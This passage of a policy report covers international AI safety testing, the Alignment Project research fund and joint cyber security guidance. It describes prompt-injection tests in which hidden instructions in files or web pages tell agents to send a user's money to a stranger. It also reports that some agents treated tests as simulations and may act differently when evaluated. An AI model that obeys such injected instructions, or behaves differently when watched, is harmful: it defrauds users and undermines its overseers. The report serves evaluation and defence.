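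On average, the human graders found 85.1 per cent of responses acceptable for one model and 73.7 per cent for the other. Results in the other languages were mostly slightly worse than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of it. On privacy, though, both models did worse in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 per cent. The models were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of them gave an acceptable response only about half the time.

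The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses, 15 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. The most common reason was that a response opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user who had a lock of hair from a named man asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the response because of its caveats, but the human grader rejected it because it was detailed enough to count as help.

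Local knowledge also helped the teams find faults in the questions. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged responses by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test for a copyright violation, but the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Testers using a literal translation of an English test set would have kept such a question and counted a harmless answer as a failure.

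Vij and colleagues call their findings indicative. Members graded a single run in each language, most languages had few graders, and two models cannot represent the whole market.

For the cyber test, the British team ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and on 13,000 prompts that France had developed for its own use. Ten attempts at each task produced 800 Cybench runs in English and Korean and 130,000 responses to the French prompts, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The Paris summary contains no success rates for this part, but it offers one practical lesson for outsiders. Having agreed on their prompts in advance, and with everyone working in UK AISI's Inspect software, the participants spent less time reconciling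 their results than in November.

### July 2025: agents, fraud and leaked information

The third exercise, from July 2025, tested agents instead of chatbots. Agents can do harm through their actions as well as their answers. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led one on cyber security. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. It does not list the United States, which had helped to lead the pilot, as a participant.

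UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that Singapore's strand included about 1,500 tasks and 1,200 tools in nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Each language had the same 156 tasks. The tools simulated services such as e-mail and payments, so that an agent could attempt fraud without harming anyone. Two anonymised models served as agents. Model A was the larger and could be used only on its developer's terms, while Model B was open-weight. Two other anonymised models, C and D, served as judges.

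Many members shared the work. Singapore ran the main tests and wrote the grading instructions. France contributed a public benchmark on hidden instructions, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English runs, and members handled translation and grading for the other languages. Australia supplemented its own officials with a university institute, the national science agency's data research arm and three specialist organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A government with few testers of its own can take part this way if it has researchers to call on.

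The criteria for passing depended on the type of task. If the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, the agent passed only by refusing outright. Other tasks were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed these if the hidden instruction had no effect. The remaining tasks were innocent but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages that included a password. The agent passed these by completing the task safely or asking the user what to do.

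About 40 per cent of the English runs passed across both models. Model A's pass rate was highest in English, at about 57 per cent, and Model B's was highest in French, at about 35 per cent. Averaged over all languages, the pass rate was about 46 per cent for Model A and 23 per cent for Model B. In the earlier chatbot exercise, the best combinations of model and topic reached about 99 per cent. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison only suggests that safeguards that work in conversation may fail once a model can take actions.

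The pass rate of 40 per cent reflects both safety and competence. The failed runs include those in which an agent refused an innocent request or could not operate the tools needed for a vague one, as well as those in which it did harm. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks. The French team argued for looking at each type of task separately.

The Canadian team's results for Farsi show how a government relying on raw scores could mistake low capability for safety. Agents seemed harder to attack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but this was because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi, including malicious ones. When agents did engage in a harmful task, they often finished it in English but completed only part of it in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

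Some agents also showed signs of recognising that the situation was artificial. One agent, asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and described the task as a simulation. In the English tests, the graders noticed at least two such cases for Model A and five for Model B. An agent that treats a task as a simulation may behave differently in a real one, so Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools.

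The number of tasks limits what anyone can conclude about a single language. With 156 tasks and a pass rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is about eight percentage points in either direction. Model B's rates of 24.4 per cent in English and 20.5 per cent in Farsi differ by only six tasks. Each agent also attempted each task only once. Translation added further noise, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the matching tool.

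### Why a lenient judge matters

Grading by hand was the most laborious part of the work, and using models as judges would greatly reduce that labour. In Singapore's strand, however, Model C disagreed with the human graders on about 23 per cent of runs on average, with rates from 15 to 36 per cent depending on the language. Model D disagreed on about 28 per cent on average, with rates from 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, for which a foreign institute would find it hardest to hire graders.

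The judges made some obvious errors, such as classifying as innocent a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account. In other cases, an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The humans failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task. In most languages the judges were more lenient than the humans, but in Mandarin both judges were stricter.

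An invented example shows how a lenient judge affects a result. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, of which 40 are truly safe and 60 unsafe. The judge wrongly fails 10 per cent of the safe runs and wrongly passes 30 per cent of the unsafe ones.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly safe | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Truly unsafe | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 54 | 46 | 100 |

The measured pass rate is 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.36 + 0.18 = 54 per cent, although only 40 per cent of the runs were safe. The judge still catches most unsafe runs, but an agent that usually fails appears to pass more often than not. The judge is wrong on 4 + 18 = 22 runs in 100, close to Model C's average disagreement with the human graders.

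The disagreement rate alone does not show whether the reported pass rate is too high or too low. A strict judge that failed 18 of the safe runs and passed 4 of the unsafe ones would also be wrong on 22 runs, but would give a pass rate of 26 per cent. Judge errors can also distort comparisons between languages. If the first judge were less accurate in another language and passed half of the unsafe runs there, the pass rate would be 36 + 30 = 66 per cent. The agent would appear 12 points safer in that language even though it behaved in exactly the same way.

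A tester who knows both error rates can correct the figure. The true rate is the measured rate minus the judge's pass rate on unsafe runs, divided by its pass rate on safe runs minus its pass rate on unsafe runs. In the example this gives (0.54 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.40. To estimate the error rates, people have to grade a sample of runs in each language. A country that supplies a few fluent graders therefore makes the automated results in its language usable for everyone else.

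The published pass rates do not contain this error, because Seah and colleagues calculated them from the human grades. But the human grades are not definitive either, because the graders disagreed about whether unblocking a website is always unsafe and whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Part of the measured disagreement between judges and people therefore comes from questions with no agreed answer.

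The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. The original instructions asked the judge to decide whether a task was malicious before grading the run, although the testers already knew. The French team wrote a version without this step and tried it on a model of its own. South Korea varied the size of the agents' models and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception that might have been a judging error.

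### Which settings change a cyber score

The British-led strand examined how much an agent's score depends on the tester's choices. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined them for the analysis. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU's role in the testing. Two open-weight models, called E and F, attempted the 40 tasks in Cybench and the 79 in another benchmark, Intercode. In both, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking a code. Each agent had ten attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. The testers then changed one setting at a time.

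The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. In one comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5 per cent on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5 per cent and 8.2 per cent respectively. Changing the instructions had no significant effect. Removing a single tool had no significant effect either, because the agents usually found a way round it. Without the tool for running Python programs, they ran them from the command line, which used many more tokens.

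Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Model E's success rate fell once the temperature rose above 0.85, while Model F's hardly changed. At high temperatures Model E tried a greater variety of actions, but more of them were unproductive. Between the lowest and highest settings on Intercode, the number of distinct actions rose by about 142 per cent and the average score fell by about 39 per cent. Model F had additional settings that excluded unlikely words, which may have prevented a similar drop.

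The list of key findings at the end of the paper reverses the two models, giving Model F as the one that declined, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The detailed analyses are more credible because several of them, using different methods, point to Model E. Either way, the practical advice is to try a few settings on a handful of tasks before running the full test.

Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced hardly any extra successes, and returns had begun to diminish before 1 million. Model E reached the original limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was often repeating itself, and more tokens only prolonged the repetition. Model F tended to give up early. Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may benefit from a higher limit, so testers should find the point of diminishing returns again for each generation of models.

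The test environment caused some of the failures. A search of failed Intercode attempts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" found signs of faults in 13 per cent of Model E's attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. One task required a file from the internet that the agents could not reach, although it opened normally in a web browser. Another named a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four failures in ten attempts. The percentages are rough, because an agent's own slow program can also time out, and a capable agent could still have solved the affected tasks. But such faults make a model look less dangerous than it is, which is a worse error in a security test than making it look more dangerous.

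Repeating each task was useful because results often varied between attempts. On Intercode, Model E succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 49 per cent of tasks, and Model F did so in 57 per cent, so a single attempt would have given an arbitrary result for about half the benchmark. This is a reason for caution about Singapore's strand, where each agent had only one attempt at each task, though the tasks there were of a different kind. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so an institute with little money could stop at five and lose little precision.

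### What governments did with the results

No government decision based on the exercises appears in the members' published accounts. The design of the exercises made such a decision unlikely. In the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named both language models but did not disclose which results belonged to which, and in the third it withheld the names as well. Anonymity probably made it easier for ten members to agree on publication, but a ministry deciding whether to buy or restrict a particular model cannot look up its score. The Network also warned in Paris against reading the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release.

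The effect on testing practice is easier to see. The second and third exercises showed that judge models need human checks, and the Network's 2026 guidance requires them. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, cites the Singapore-led testing in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), where it discusses how safety training can weaken in languages other than English. ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The citation does not show that any developer changed a model in response.

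The network does not appear to have run a fourth joint exercise. The January 2026 papers describe the previous year's tests, and UK AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no new joint test, only plans for more guidance, particularly on agents. Agents have meanwhile improved greatly. Models E and F failed about nine in ten attempts at Cybench, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on the much harder Zero Energy range. The joint findings on faulty environments and lenient judges probably still hold, but those on token limits and temperature need retesting on current models.

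## The Alignment Project: a shared fund for safety research

The Alignment Project, a fund led by UK AISI, pays for research into making future models safer, whereas the Network's joint tests measure how existing models behave. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend, without harmful side effects and under human control. Some of the work is purely mathematical, so researchers can do it in countries whose governments have no access to unreleased models.

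### Who contributes

UK AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It announced the first grants on 20 February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that new backers had raised the total to £27 million by then. The announcements give few individual amounts and do not state Britain's share.

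| Backer | Joined | Contribution stated |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and two British research funders, UKRI and ARIA | July 2025 | No separate amounts |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research organisation CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to CA$1 million |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources, no amount |
| Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No amounts |
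| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | No amount |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | No amount |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | No amounts |

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* mentions Anthropic's computing resources. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) lists Amazon's credits as an addition to the original £15 million.

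Canada's contribution is worth about £550,000, or 2 per cent of the enlarged fund, at the exchange rate in the announcement by the Government of Canada (2025). Davidson explains that the money is specifically for Canadian research. CIFAR gives four projects CA$165,000 (about £90,000) each for one year, with a possible second year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. The first year costs CA$660,000, so extending all four projects at the same rate would bring the total to CA$1.32 million, more than the CA$1 million promised.

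Grants across the fund range from £50,000 to £1 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* puts the first round at over £27 million for over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000, so the Canadian grants are at the small end.

### From call to final report

UK AISI sets the research priorities with guidance from seven outside advisers. Projects must address either how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that do not attempt them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* breaks these questions down by discipline, so that an economist or a mathematician can find a suitable problem. It covers some areas in more detail than others, mostly because the institute and its collaborators had already worked on them. Applicants could also propose topics not on the list.

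Applicants had six weeks, until 10 September 2025, to submit an expression of interest, with at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with a university, non-profit organisation or company. PhD students could normally take part only as collaborators. Independent researchers could ask for a host organisation to manage the grant.

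UK AISI staff, known as research sponsors, then assessed the proposals. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. The timetable allowed only one week for this, and more than 800 applications arrived. Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to develop a full proposal and budget with a sponsor. The sponsors did not sit on the final assessment panel, since they might have favoured proposals they had helped to write. A selection board made the funding decisions, and each backer could also score applications by its own criteria.

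The successful applicant's employer signs an agreement with one or more of the funders. UK AISI's terms are not negotiable, but other funders may set different ones. Universities and non-profits receive grants that cover all eligible costs, while companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if UK AISI funds them directly.

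The funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after the researchers report their progress. A host organisation therefore needs enough cash to pay salaries before the funding arrives, which is easier for a university than for a small non-profit. Researchers typically have a monthly call with their sponsor. If they cannot finish the project, the funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. At the end, UK AISI's project team checks a final report against the agreed results.

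Researchers own what they produce, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it and to license it to others. It could use this licence to pass findings to partner governments. Researchers have no general duty to publish, though applicants must explain how their findings will reach the people who need them. The funders decide on any restrictions case by case, and private investors may want to protect commercial information.

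### The first awards

Applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 applications and announced 60 awards, a success rate of less than one in thirteen. The 60 projects are in eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 countries received no awards.

In one of the Canadian projects, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them, a problem that every testing body has. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in a million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of catching a single case. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would need about three million requests without a failure. Jiang plans to use statistical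 tools designed for rare events, which researchers seldom apply to language models. A common one is importance sampling, in which the tester tries more of the inputs that are likely to cause a failure and then adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for this. If such tools work on language models, institutes could compare models that show no failures in an ordinary test.

The non-profit LawZero is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible, to reduce the risk of deception. Another part records the source and trustworthiness of information from the web, to help the model separate fact from opinion.

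Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal values during training. Training can end in many solutions, and it is hard to predict which one current optimisers will reach. Silverstein helped develop an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The project will test it at a larger scale and examine whether it can steer training away from simple but misaligned solutions.

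Other grants went to economists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember or deliberately forget. Another Stanford project, led by Ben Van Roy, will build a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous, misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

All these descriptions are of plans, not findings. Based on the recommended project lengths, the shortest projects could have ended by summer 2026, and the longest should run until about the end of 2027.

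UK AISI promised to open a second round in summer 2026. By August it said on its website, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

### A shared fund compared with national grants

Canada funds safety research through both national grants and the Alignment Project. In June 2025 CIFAR announced ten national grants of CA$100,000 each for one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). The four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project receive more money, plus computing resources and expert support.

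A shared fund saves on fixed costs. Any call for proposals needs research priorities, an application system, legal terms and checks on applicants, and much of this costs the same for four projects as for sixty. Canada could use UK AISI's call instead of designing another one. Reviewers are also easier to find for a shared fund. Few people can judge an alignment proposal, and in a small country many of them will be applicants or will work with one.

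In return, a partner gives up some control over the agenda. UK AISI wrote the priorities and ran the competition. Canada kept some influence by reserving its money for Canadian researchers, and like every backer it could score applications by its own criteria. But if every partner reserved its money this way, the fund would be little more than a set of national grants with a common application form. Proposals from different countries would no longer compete for the same money, so a weaker project in one country could be funded over a stronger one in another.

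National programmes can also fund research on questions that matter more at home. CIFAR has launched research networks on synthetic evidence in the legal system and on linguistic inequality, neither of which fits the Alignment Project's two questions well. A government with its own programme also decides when the next funding call opens. The Canadian and Australian institutes could not count on a second shared round once UK AISI had changed its plans.

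A government that wants to support only a few alignment projects will probably get better value from joining a shared fund than from setting up a new one. Governments whose priorities differ from the fund's will also need a national programme.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon support it too. All four make money from AI, so they have reason to prefer research that makes their products easier to sell over research that suggests developing them more slowly. Researchers who hope for another grant might avoid unwelcome topics without anyone asking them to. UK AISI is also in an awkward position because it tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic while both support its research fund.

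OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of already vetted projects that can be funded. This is plausible for the first round, because applications closed five months before OpenAI announced its grant. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer the money. OpenAI says it wants outside researchers to explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, in case today's leading methods stop working.

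However, this is a company's promise about one round. The fund's rules allow each backer to score applications by its own criteria, and the guidance makes no exception for AI companies. A rule excluding these companies from scoring would be a stronger safeguard.

Some advisers may also have conflicts of interest. Zico Kolter is on OpenAI's board, as Transformer noted, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. The advisers' stated role is to guide the direction of the research, not to choose projects. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but did not explain what it would do about them.

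### What a country with a small research budget can obtain

Researchers can win grants even if their government has not contributed to the fund. The UK AI Security Institute opened the competition to universities, start-ups, non-profits and independent teams worldwide, according to its *How to apply*. The only public bodies among the named backers are from Britain, Canada and Australia, so at least five of the eight countries that received awards had none. The United States is one of them. France may be another, since Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics shares a grant with Piotr Dworczak of Northwestern University, according to TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), but the money may go through Northwestern.

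Researchers from countries that do not contribute can also receive computing credits and advice from UK AISI. A government that contributes mainly gains certainty. Canada knew that its money would go to Canadian projects, whereas a small country could easily have won nothing in the open competition. For CA$1 million, a government could pay for six one-year grants of the Canadian size and have a say in the selection. It would not gain access to unreleased models, which the support does not include.

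While the Alignment Project is closed, UK AISI's other grants are the obvious alternative. One of them, the Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025. It offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project and was open to foreign universities and non-profits, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

A country with few experienced researchers will find it harder to benefit from the Alignment Project. Applicants who cannot show relevant past work are less likely to succeed, and the fund does not pay for training because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. Such a country has to train people first, and national grants are better suited to that. For example, each of CIFAR's ten national grants supports up to two postdoctoral researchers.

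## Joint guidance and warnings from cyber security agencies

National cyber security agencies, which protect government and other important networks from attack, also work together on AI. Most are older than the AI institutes, and they were already publishing joint advice and exchanging reports on attackers. A smaller country can take part through an agency it already has and does not need access to unreleased models.

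### The guidelines of November 2023

On 27 November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidelines for developers of AI systems. Britain had founded its AI Safety Institute earlier that month. Twenty-three organisations "co-sealed" the guidelines, meaning they put their official seals on them (CISA, 2023).

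The organisations came from 18 countries, according to the NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. The countries were the G7 members, Australia, South Korea, Chile, Czechia, Estonia, Israel, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Poland and Singapore. Ten of the 18 countries do not belong to the Network of AI institutes in their own right, so the cyber agencies reached governments that the institutes have not.

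The NCSC's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* apply to all machine learning, not only frontier models. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that build products on an existing model, such as a bank that connects its customer service to an American model. Most companies in a country without a frontier developer are in this position. The agencies hold the provider of an AI system responsible for security, because users can seldom judge the risks.

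Two of the attacks the agencies had in mind are specific to AI. In prompt injection, an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model reads, as the Network's testers later did with agents. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data that a model learns from. The agencies divided their advice into four stages.

- Secure design: developers work out who might attack the system and what would happen if the AI part failed. They check that the task needs AI at all, and restrict the actions the system can trigger, such as changing files. They treat a model from outside as untrusted code and isolate it.
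- Secure development: they hold suppliers to their own security standards and record where the training data came from. They also keep track of models, data and prompts, so that they can restore a clean version after an attack.
- Secure deployment: they protect the model from theft and tampering, and publish a digital fingerprint of its files so that users can detect changes. They release a system only after security tests, including simulated attacks, and tell users about its known limitations.
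- Secure operation and maintenance: they monitor what goes into the system and what comes out. They test a major update as if it were a new product, because a small change to data or prompts can alter a model's behaviour, and they share what they learn about vulnerabilities.

The agencies left tests of safety and fairness out of the guidelines. A developer could follow all of this advice and still release a model that is very good at breaking into other people's systems.

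### Later guidance on data, agents and running costs

In May 2025 agencies from four countries, including the US National Security Agency (NSA), published more detailed advice on data security in *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025). The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) summarised the three main risks: data from outside suppliers may be unreliable, an attacker may have tampered with the data, and the data a system receives in use may gradually become different from the data it was trained on.

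The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, groups the risks of AI agents under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. In one scenario about privileges, a company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finances, e-mail and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step.

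The agencies therefore advise organisations never to give an agent unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. This is stricter than their 2023 guidelines, which explained how to build AI systems securely but did not tell organisations to keep those systems away from important work. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which fits what graders saw in the Network's third joint test.

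In October 2026 the agencies issued guidance on the cost of using AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance*, they described attacks that use up an organisation's token allowance or run up its bill. They suggested reserving capacity for cyber defence and spreading work across several providers. They also said that operators of critical infrastructure should be able to continue manually if AI becomes unavailable. This advice is especially relevant outside the United States, as the American export order of June had shown.

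| Text | Date | Leading or publishing agency | Countries of the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI development | November 2023 | United Kingdom, with the United States | 18 countries |
| AI data security | May 2025 | United States | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| AI agents | May 2026 | Australia | All Five Eyes members |
| Call to leaders on cyber risk | June 2026 | Not stated | All Five Eyes members |
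| Token consumption | October 2026 | Canada | All Five Eyes members |

### The Five Eyes call of June 2026

The 2023 guidelines were about protecting AI systems from attackers. On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries issued a warning about attackers who use AI, addressed to boards and chief executives rather than technical staff. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and put the timeline at months rather than years.

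They recommended five actions:

1. Disconnect systems that do not need to be reachable from outside, and isolate them.
2. Install security updates faster.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Limit who can use critical systems, and require strong authentication.
5. Rehearse the response to an attack, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

They also encouraged organisations to use AI in their own defence, for example to find vulnerabilities and spot unusual behaviour.

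The agencies conceded that the five actions were "not new". The urgency comes from AI, which they said was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and the first attack that uses it. If an organisation installs updates once a month, a published fix waits about two weeks on average. That may be tolerable if attackers need a month to work out how to exploit the weakness, but if they need only a few hours, nearly every fix for a serious weakness will be installed too late.

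The agencies gave little evidence. Their three-page statement cites no studies or figures and, as the Hindustan Times' *AI-powered cyber threats are months away, not years* noted, did not name any company or model. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) added some detail two days later. It said that defenders' time to respond had in some cases fallen from days or weeks to hours, and that attackers already used AI for voice scams and for combining several weaknesses into one attack. It based this on its own advisory and threat assessments, and mentioned its part in Project Glasswing, whose members receive Anthropic's strongest cyber models for defensive work. UK AISI's results for Claude Mythos Preview had also been public since April. The agencies may also have had classified evidence that outsiders can't check.

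The advice to start with the basics has better support than the forecast. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, in the NCSC's annual review for the year to August 2026, 88 per cent of incidents among large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on applications open to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and attacks on remote access. The five actions address most of these directly. The figure does not measure how many of the attackers used AI.

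The forecast is hard to judge because the agencies predicted that models would exceed "current industry expectations" without saying what those were. Later test results at least lend it some support. In December, after two OpenAI models had completed UK AISI's Zero Energy range, the NCSC spoke of "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Another NCSC prediction is easier to check. The agency expects that by 2028 criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure, according to the *NCSC Annual Review* by the trade association techUK.

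The same review offers a little evidence for using AI in cyber defence. In a pilot called Project DROMOS, the NCSC used frontier models to search government code and found hundreds of potential weaknesses. Staff have to check each one, so it matters a great deal how many were real.

### Who receives classified information

One agency usually leads work on a public text and publishes it, and the others add their names. Agencies in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada have each led. Public guidance often carries the Traffic Light Protocol label TLP:CLEAR, which means that anyone may pass it on, so Chile's agency gets the same text as Australia's.

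The five governments share classified reports separately, over secure networks. These reports might cover which foreign service is using a particular model, or a software weakness that nobody has fixed. Publishing the first could expose a source, and publishing the second would help attackers. The governments do not disclose how much of this material concerns AI. The clearest public sign that some of it does is a clause in the British-Canadian partnership of October 2026 about using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting.

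Five Eyes members receive more than other allies because their cyber agencies are closely tied to their signals intelligence services, which intercept foreign communications. The Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies are part of such services, and the NSA is one itself, so CISA is the only exception. The five services have exchanged intelligence for decades under arrangements that grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946, and already have the secure networks, vetted staff and common rules for handling secrets that a new partner would first have to set up.

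Other allies also receive classified material, for example through NATO or under bilateral agreements. But an agency normally needs the consent of the country that supplied the material before passing it on. If a British report on an AI-assisted attack draws on American intelligence, Britain may be able to send it to New Zealand under existing rules but have to ask the United States before sending it to Norway.

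Five Eyes membership does not guarantee access to AI models. In June 2026 the Canadian government confirmed that it had obtained Mythos 5 and was using it to test the security of critical systems, according to Global News' *Five Eyes issue ‘call to action’*. The United States soon issued an export order that made no exception for its intelligence allies, although American agencies signed a joint warning with them ten days later.

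### New Zealand and Norway compared

New Zealand is not a member of the Network, and Britain has announced no AI partnership with it like those with Australia and Canada. It takes part in this cooperation mainly through its National Cyber Security Centre, part of the Government Communications Security Bureau, the country's signals intelligence service. The Centre signed all five texts in the table but did not lead any of them.

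The centre's head, Catriona Robinson, told organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. According to NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), the centre was using frontier models and working with their providers to understand the risks. It did not name the models, but they presumably did not include Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which Anthropic had suspended for all customers at the time. The centre was also learning from suppliers that had tested frontier models, and helping government departments build security into their digital purchases.

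New Zealand's programme is modest and mostly turns other people's findings into advice for New Zealanders. This is a sensible use of the partnership for a small country, because its agency can compare suppliers' claims with what four larger allies report in confidence, which a published evaluation does not allow. But New Zealand does not publish what it receives or contributes, so outsiders cannot tell how useful the comparison is.

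Norway has a similar population and also signed the 2023 guidelines, but it is not in the Five Eyes and did not sign the four later texts. It can still read them, because all four are public. But it misses the chance to comment on drafts and the regular flow of intelligence behind them, so it has to arrange its contacts separately. Its statement of intent with Britain, which involves both countries' cyber agencies, is one such arrangement. The table does not list all the joint guidance on AI, and Norway's absence from four of the texts does not prove that the Five Eyes have excluded it.

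### Shared research or endorsement

The agencies describe their own roles inconsistently. In November 2023 the NCSC called the guidelines "UK-developed" and said that agencies from 17 other countries would "endorse and co-seal" them, but in the same announcement it said that it had developed them in cooperation with those agencies. The NSA wrote of agencies "co-sealing" the 2025 text on data, while NCSC-NZ said in *Artificial intelligence (AI) data security* (2025) that it had "co-authored" the guidance. Canada is named as a co-author of the guidance on agents, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's announcement, *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, says only that the Centre "joined" the Australian agency in releasing it.

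The 2023 guidelines show some signs of wider contributions. Their reading list includes several German documents, an Australian introduction to AI, and Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify. The drafters knew this work, though they could have found it without help from the co-signers. They thanked 17 companies and research organisations, nearly all of them American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None was from the smaller signatories.

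Without a record of who wrote what, a signature shows only that an agency endorsed the text. Endorsement is still useful, because a small agency gets a text it would have struggled to write alone, and a company that sells in several of the 18 countries gets the same advice in each. Co-signers can also spread the text further. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published a translation of *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2024) into Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea, which had not signed.

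It is much harder to find out whether developers follow the advice. The guidelines are voluntary, and nobody certifies that companies comply. When the guidelines came out, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, by NCSC official Claire W, promised regular reviews and asked for feedback on how organisations had implemented them, but there appear to be no public figures on the response. The best trace of official use is in the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which lists the guidelines among its references.

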